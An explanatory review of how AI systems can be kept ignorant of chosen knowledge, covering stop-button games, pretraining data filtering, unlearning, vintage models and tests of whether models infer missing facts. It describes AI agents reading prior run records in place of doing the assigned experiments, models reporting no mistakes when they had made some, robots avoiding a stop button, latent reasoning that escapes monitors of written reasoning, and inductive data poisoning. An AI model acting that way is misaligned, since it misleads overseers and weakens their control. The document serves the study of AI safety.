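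Leaving out some of what people want does more harm as an agent gets better at pursuing the wants it knows about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an objective that omits some of what people care about can make them worse off without limit. The robot can keep sacrificing what is omitted for small gains in what the objective includes.

Excluding the hypothesis that people give misleading answers could make the off-switch game safer. The robot would then always gain by asking, provided that it still thought its plan might be either good or bad. Neth rejects this restriction because an AI needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and because errors in that model can themselves stop an AI from deferring. The robot that misread Alice illustrates the second problem.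 Without the 5% chance of a mistake, it expects 40 whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to ask. If it does ask and she refuses, it cannot update by Bayes' rule, because all its hypotheses had ruled that answer out.

Hiding the stop button from a robot can also prevent it from learning what the operator wants. Suppose the operator presses the button whenever a warehouse robot heads for a door that people are using. The robot could learn to use another door if it knew about the button, but if it attributes the halts to its motor, it will keep choosing the same door and the operator will have to keep stopping it.

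## Language models trained without selected knowledge

The robots in these simulations had only a few features or goals to consider, so researchers could simply leave one out. Nobody can do that with a large language model, whose hypotheses are whatever its billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, can express. A network flexible enough to learn chemistry can also learn about chemical weapons. Developers have more control over the text it learns from, and can use *data filtering* to remove chosen material before training. Filtering withholds data but doesn't delete any hypothesis, because the network could still represent the missing facts.

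A filtered model, unlike a robot whose prior rules out a working stop button, can learn the missing facts when someone supplies them, and it may infer some from related text that the filter left in. Most filtering experiments are meant to prevent misuse, especially of models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They also provide the best measurements so far of how long this kind of ignorance lasts and what its drawbacks are.

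### Building a filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage filter to remove text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous topics, and a simple program searched the training text for these terms. This search cleared about 92% of documents. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model, because it processed only the flagged documents.

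O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the search flagged. This was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Much of the discarded text was probably harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a filter from this work catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

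A filter that does well on test documents may do badly on real ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write some. The most accurate detector on these was a large model with written instructions, but it took too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used a small model trained for the task. When they added the large model as a second step, the combined filter slightly raised the score that a model trained on the filtered text got on a test of dangerous knowledge.

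The small detector alone lowered that score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance, though this is only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering mainly lowered performance in chemistry and biology.

### How ignorant the models were

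O'Brien and colleagues needed a test that a model couldn't pass by clever guessing. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

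On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of unwanted text. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

They then trained the filtered models on biology text related to the removed material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models.

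Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this protection would now cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the bigger obstacle. The research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they think genuinely dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

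Supplying the information in a prompt is even easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still understand the subject. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it works well alongside filtering, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text.

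O'Brien and colleagues also had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. The filtered models often scored higher on hazardous biology afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, without giving them a consistent set of wrong beliefs.

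### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about something harmless can contain a few informative sentences about the removed subject. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from snippets in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

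To label the tokens, the researchers used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can describe, and picked out about 600 medical ones. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with nearby tokens that activated one. Labeling the whole training text this way would have been too slow, so they trained a small classifier on the results. One version of the filter let the model read the marked tokens but didn't train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

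Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

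Filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. Rathi and Radford trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity, and these identified medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. When they taught the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with replaced tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can tell text it has trained on from text it hasn't. An AI could therefore have some sign that a subject is missing, as in the story of the AI that notices a cognitive block, though these models were far too weak to act on it.

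*Position* (2026) warns that precise filters that need little compute can also be used to suppress knowledge of historical events or viewpoints. It adds that someone who filters a public dataset can change other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### What happens as models grow

The gap in knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models get larger. A larger filtered model learns some of the missing subject from the remaining data, but an unfiltered model of the same size learns more. Maiwald and colleagues measured this in models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones.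 On non-viral proteins, they gained 99% as much.

Rathi and Radford found the same widening gap in language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it in models with up to 5 billion. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more specific facts, which a filtered model can't get from the remaining text.

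These results are evidence against models quickly recovering withheld knowledge from neighbouring text, at least when the models are this small and the subject is full of arbitrary detail. A model can infer that 333 isn't prime, but it would struggle to infer the results of an experiment nobody has described to it.

Larger models also took more computing to retrain in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, but even a model with 3 billion parameters cost only about $80 to retrain. Retraining as a share of the original training rose with model size in their experiments but fell in Rathi and Radford's. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, which may explain some of the difference.

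### Putting knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data requires accurate labels, and a developer who wants one model trained on virology and another without it has to train both. Some researchers instead train a single network on all the data but confine what it learns about a chosen subject to one part of it, which they can later remove.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with a small part of each layer set aside for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only this part. For some of the other articles, they switched it off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set its parameters to zero.

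The resulting model was worse at biology than two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It retained more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the second filtered model, but less than the first. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in computing would.

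The method works well even when some labels are missing, because once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

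Roland and colleagues built a version with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run can then produce a model that includes any combination of the four modules. With complete labels, the results closely matched those of separately filtered models at every size they tested. When they labelled only half the data, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. They warn that subjects that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method.

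Both methods have to start at the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved knowledge within models that were already trained. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Jin and colleagues copied the experts that the models used much more often for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained the copies on hazardous text and trained the original experts to work without the copies. In a model with 35 billion parameters, removing the copies lowered the score on hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on general knowledge by less than 3 points.

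The removal largely lasted through 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, which raised the hazardous score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts for this training and took them out afterward, so those experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge the model regained. A developer can do this before release, but people who download the public model don't have those experts, so the result is weaker evidence of what would happen if they trained it further.

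### Unlearning after training

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a trained model by adjusting its parameters. A common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal response to unwanted text towards a random pattern while keeping its response to other text the same. A model treated with RMU can appear to have less of the unwanted knowledge than one trained on filtered data, but the knowledge is easier to restore. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. The models trained on filtered data needed 85 million to 92 million, and the one with the removed part needed 92 million.

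Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered the 35-billion-parameter model's hazardous-biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, but the same 250 million tokens of ordinary training raised it to 78.3%. Roland and colleagues found that training on a small sample of the removed subject mostly reversed the effect of a different unlearning method.

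In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a form of unlearning that runs throughout training. They removed medical documents, and every 50 steps used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, and the last shows how much medical text it needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text.

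| Method | Extra error on medicine | Extra error on biology | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Adding RMU to a filtered model produced the largest error on medicine but hardly slowed relearning, so a model's current test error is a poor guide to how quickly it can relearn. Suppression during training slowed relearning about 20-fold and harmed performance on biology only a little more than filtering alone. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3-fold in the smallest models.

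Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text these models originally trained on. The figures for filtering are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller, and the two papers' tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could, and learning the articles' style and vocabulary may account for much of that improvement. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about the facts.

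### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to exclude knowledge is to instruct the model not to use it. This resembles an agent that has information about its stop button but plans as if the button did nothing. However, nothing forces the model to keep the knowledge out of its reasoning.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), Asai, Lin and colleagues told three language models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. In one test, they set the cutoff up to nine years before a named historical event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. They used only events that the model could date correctly, so any failure meant the model had not ignored what it knew. Given a basic instruction, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) followed it 72% of the time.

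The models did worse when later events affected the answer without appearing in the question. GPT-4o succeeded on 50.5% of these questions with the basic instruction, but only 25.1% when Asai and colleagues also told it to think step by step. They suspect that the model recalled relevant later events as it reasoned and then used them. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the other two models' success rates, one of them only slightly, but it helped Llama 3.3 on the simpler questions about whether an event had occurred.

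The best prompts asked the model to restate its cutoff date and then briefly recall relevant facts from before it. These prompts raised GPT-4o's success rate on the harder questions to 66.4% and Llama 3.3's on the simpler ones to 89.5%. That may be good enough for some historical research, but it is a weak safeguard for a model that has a reason to use knowledge from after the cutoff. These models are no longer among the best, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. A vintage language model is trained only on text from before the cutoff, so it has no later knowledge to suppress.

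### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering might also make a model itself less dangerous, for instance by removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might learn to predict that an AI assistant will be treacherous, and then act that way itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI and text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained other models on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly.

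Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. One question was whether to design its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
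|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect confusion rather than an inclination to misbehave. The model with good examples chose the good action far more often than guessing would explain.

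The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues trained the models to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the original training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

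Filtering lowered average scores on seven ability tests from 49% to 48%, and adding good examples lowered them to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also tested only one size of model. OpenAI notes in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that the study left open whether the effect would hold in frontier models, survive the training that teaches them to reason, and appear in realistic tasks.

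O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removal works better for precise facts than for tendencies. Hazardous biology consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily supply them. A tendency such as rudeness or deceit requires no special facts, and a model may need to see examples of it to learn what to avoid. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that their filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one, so removal can affect tendencies too, but the filtering left the model with few examples of how an AI should act when the stakes are high. They still see a use for removing some technical knowledge about AI, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use these to work out when people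 are watching.

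## Tests of whether language models discover what they were never taught

Even if a developer removes every description of how people monitor a model's reasoning, the model may still work it out, either from clues left in its training text or later by reasoning and experiment. In theory, an ideal learner with enough data rebuilds whatever its designer removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* mostly stayed ignorant of what was removed, but they were small. Tests of stronger models mostly use harmless puzzles instead of deliberately removing knowledge, so they provide less direct evidence.

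### Clues scattered through the training data

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single document contains. They gave Paris the label "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on its distance and direction from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. Distances to a few cities are enough to locate a point on a map, but each document gave only one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and they added noise so that the model couldn't match the distances to figures it had memorised. The training data had 5,045 examples for each of five disguised cities and never asked which cities they were.

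The researchers then asked the trained models that question and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. The trained models had therefore probably worked out the locations during training.

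No training document identified City 50337, so a filter for such documents would have removed nothing. But the experiment made the inference easier than usual, because the training data contained little besides clues to the city's identity, and the label made it clear that there was one thing to learn about. In another task, the model was given inputs and outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions. It identified the functions better than chance, but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they gave to both.

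In later experiments, models drew broader conclusions from narrow data. In one described by Evans (2026) in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as risk-loving. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also collected 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, as a way to poison training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes these facts as individually harmless and not enough to identify him. A filter that checks one document at a time would probably let all 90 through.

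A model can also combine facts it already knows. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) had models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when meaningless text (the numbers from 1 to 300) followed the question, and did worse without it. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

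These questions are relevant to a filter that removes a conclusion but leaves the facts that imply it. A model that can combine those facts without writing anything down could reach the conclusion without anyone who monitors its written reasoning noticing. But the models in this test already knew all the facts they needed, so the results don't show that a model can supply a missing one. No one in these experiments removed a fact from a frontier model's original training data and checked whether the model inferred it anyway. The experiments show that removing every statement of a fact may not be enough to keep a model from inferring it, but they don't show how often removal fails.

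### What models trained on old text lose

Vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, have much larger gaps in their knowledge than any safety filter would create. This makes them useful for measuring how much missing knowledge reduces a model's abilities. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It compares this model with a "modern twin" that had the same design and used the same amount of computing but was trained on web pages.

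The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, its lead on those tests fell by about half. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Some of the remaining difference comes from transcription errors rather than missing knowledge. All of talkie's training text came from scans of printed pages, and the software that turned them into text made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A developer who filters modern digital text wouldn't have this problem.

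Old-fashioned language affects scores too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They tested common sense by having models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed scenes that required modern knowledge, then rewrote some of the others in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two modern models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, and three vintage ones. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on pre-1900 text.

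| Model | Modern topics removed | Then rewritten in older prose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 | −7.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 | +1.1 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 | +3.7 |

Removing modern topics changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points, but rewriting the scenes reduced Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. More than half of TypewriterLM's apparent deficit in common sense therefore depended on how the questions were worded. The rest may be because little text survives from before 1913, another drawback that a filter on modern text would mostly avoid.

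Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program, although digital computers didn't exist in 1930. The prompt included several example functions in Python, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, but they slowly improved with size. All their correct solutions were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

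That answer suggests some grasp of inverse operations. But the model didn't rediscover programming, because the examples had already shown it what a program looks like. The test is better evidence about the risk that a user supplies a few examples of a deliberately withheld subject and the model extends them. Vintage models could extend them only slightly, but a frontier model can probably go much further.

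### Checking that the knowledge is really missing

If a vintage model makes a discovery that people first made after its training cutoff, the experimenter has to know that the discovery wasn't in its training data. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents that seemed too modern, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

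Later knowledge can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. The newest AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes than older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Training a model to hold conversations can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers during this training, and the smaller version afterwards wrote in the style of internet list articles.

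One way to check a cutoff is to measure how much a description of a historical event surprises the model. Luo and colleagues measure surprise in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of description in bytes}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the description. They computed this for 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The vintage models' surprise started to rise around their cutoff dates and stayed higher for later events, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat. An average can hide a few leaked facts, so they also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when each happened. The strict score requires the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed score requires only the information. The table gives the percentage of events that earned each score.

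| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, trained for conversation | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, trained for conversation | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, original version | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-1900, trained for conversation | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low scores for later events are weak evidence that no facts about them leaked into the training data. The original TypewriterLM met the strict standard for fewer than 1% of events before its cutoff, so it would probably also fail to recall most leaked facts. A developer who tests a deliberate gap in a model's knowledge this way needs to show that the model can recall similar facts that nobody removed. A correct answer doesn't prove that a fact leaked, because the model may have guessed or inferred it.

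Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The catalogue sometimes dated a volume by the year its series began, so volumes from decades after the cutoff passed the filter.

Dating the texts was harder for Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, because collections of classical Chinese texts usually don't give publication dates. Liu wanted a model that knew nothing written after 1840, and first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered material from as late as the 20th century. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, it correctly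 predicted the next, which began in 1851.

Liu then re-dated the books and trained a new model with 983 million parameters. The first character of the 1851 name now ranked only 203rd among the model's predictions. The model was accurate on people from its own period, matching those who had died before 1800 with their courtesy names (formal names that educated people used) 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a modern model about seven times its size. For people born in 1840 or later, it was right only 35% of the time, compared with 66% for the modern model and 25% for guessing.

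The new collection still contained later writing. A search for signs of it other than those used in the cleaning rules found 14 dates from the 1840s and, in a single medical classic, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the model would have revealed this.

Measuring surprise detects large gaps in what a model has read. On a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after the cutoff, Liu's model needed 4% fewer bits per character than a modern model for events up to 1820, but 33% more for events after 1840. Relative to the modern model, it therefore needed 1.38 times as many bits per character for the later events as for the earlier ones. Liu also trained three smaller models, two of which differed only in an extra 2.7% of text, mostly later court records. The extra text lowered this ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records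 start, so the test does respond to missing sources. But it measures how much of a period's record a model has read, while a developer who wants to keep out one dangerous method needs to know whether a single document got through.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A clear success would show that a model can discover a profound idea it was never taught. But even a small amount of later text in the training data could invalidate the result, and existing models trained only on historical text are probably too weak to pass.

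Michael Hla tried something similar on a small scale with GPT-1900, a model first trained on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. Hla trained it further on physics texts, then gave it observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, including radioactive decay, the glow of hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla rewarded the model for reasoning about why its physics failed. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

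The rewards make this partial success hard to interpret. Whoever sets them knows which ideas turned out to be right, so the training can push the model towards modern physics without it discovering much for itself. The prompts also pick out the few observations that mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to find them among many that didn't. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on responses that modern language models had written freely, which could also have introduced later ideas.

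The same thing could happen to a frontier model with a deliberate gap in its knowledge. Rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks that depend on the missing knowledge may gradually restore that knowledge. GPT-1900 is therefore better evidence of whether training can guide a model to a missing idea than of whether a model would find it alone.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that today's language models could not have invented general relativity, even with everything Einstein knew. Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct when Einstein began. Experiments had confirmed one of its key assumptions to about one part in a billion, and the only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to replace the theory, and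 might have kept Vulcan instead.

Logical deduction wouldn't have helped either, because it only works out the consequences of existing assumptions. Einstein found his new assumptions by imagining a physicist in a sealed, accelerating lift, who would feel exactly as if gravity were pulling them to the floor. Zahavy believes this step depends on physical experience, which language models lack, and he suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds to experiment in. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It might also avoid an error about weak gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years.

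The historical part of this argument is more convincing than the claim about what models can't do. Einstein was able to explain the lift in words, and old books contain plenty about falling and weight, so it isn't clear that a model would need to feel acceleration to have the same idea. The proposed test may also start too late, because Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration by 1911, and a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read about the step that Zahavy considers hardest.

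Zahavy's argument also doesn't cover most of the facts that designers might want to exclude. Physicists could predict nearly everything they observed without general relativity, but a robot that doesn't know about its stop button has frequent prediction errors to explain. If Zahavy is right, a model should take longest to discover a missing idea when it predicts well without it.

### Stronger models in invented worlds

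Researchers can invent rules that no document contains and test whether frontier models discover them. This doesn't require removing anything from the models' training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causation. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA built a system in which copies of a language model spend up to 24 hours proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and running them on simulated instruments.

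As of June 2026, GPT-5.5 had discovered all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash had found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and some rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. They count the best of three attempts and don't penalise wrong rules, so they are closer to what a model can discover at its best than to what it discovers reliably.

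Early in the project, some of the systems found records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting. ARIA had to separate the runs to prevent this. A frontier model with a gap in its knowledge might do the same, since reading a file or searching the web is much easier than rediscovering a fact. Keeping a capable model ignorant therefore requires controlling what it can look up as well as what it was trained on.

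*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave models only 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of how things behave in an unfamiliar world, with no chance to experiment. The models had to infer the rules, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. In one world, force is proportional to an object's speed instead of its acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

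In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often miscalculated its size because they slipped back into ordinary physics. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an earlier mistake, the model reviewed its work and reported no mistakes.

This suggests that a familiar wrong theory can hinder discovery of the right one. The evidence is mixed on whether developers could therefore keep a model from filling a gap in its knowledge more effectively by teaching it a consistent false account than by leaving the gap blank, because false biology papers often raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on hazardous biology. GPT-5.5's success in ARIA's chemistry world also suggests that being able to run experiments may matter a great deal, although the two projects differ in many other ways.

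Both projects told the models that there were rules to find. A model with a deliberate gap may not know that anything is missing, so success in these worlds shows that a model could investigate a gap it suspected, but not that it would suspect one without being told.

### Proofs that nobody could have taught

AI systems have discovered much in mathematics that people didn't already know. In May 2026, as Zhang notes, OpenAI reported that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians helped to verify it. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Counterexamples, which might come from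 searching through many cases, made up only a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

"The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses one of the largest of these results, OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI's systems also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

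No training text could have contained these proofs, so language models must be able to do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. The proofs make deduction look far more inventive than Zahavy's account suggests, though they don't refute him, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. People had already stated the problems, and a computer can check a proof without any experiment. A model has neither advantage when it must notice for itself that some fact about the world is missing.

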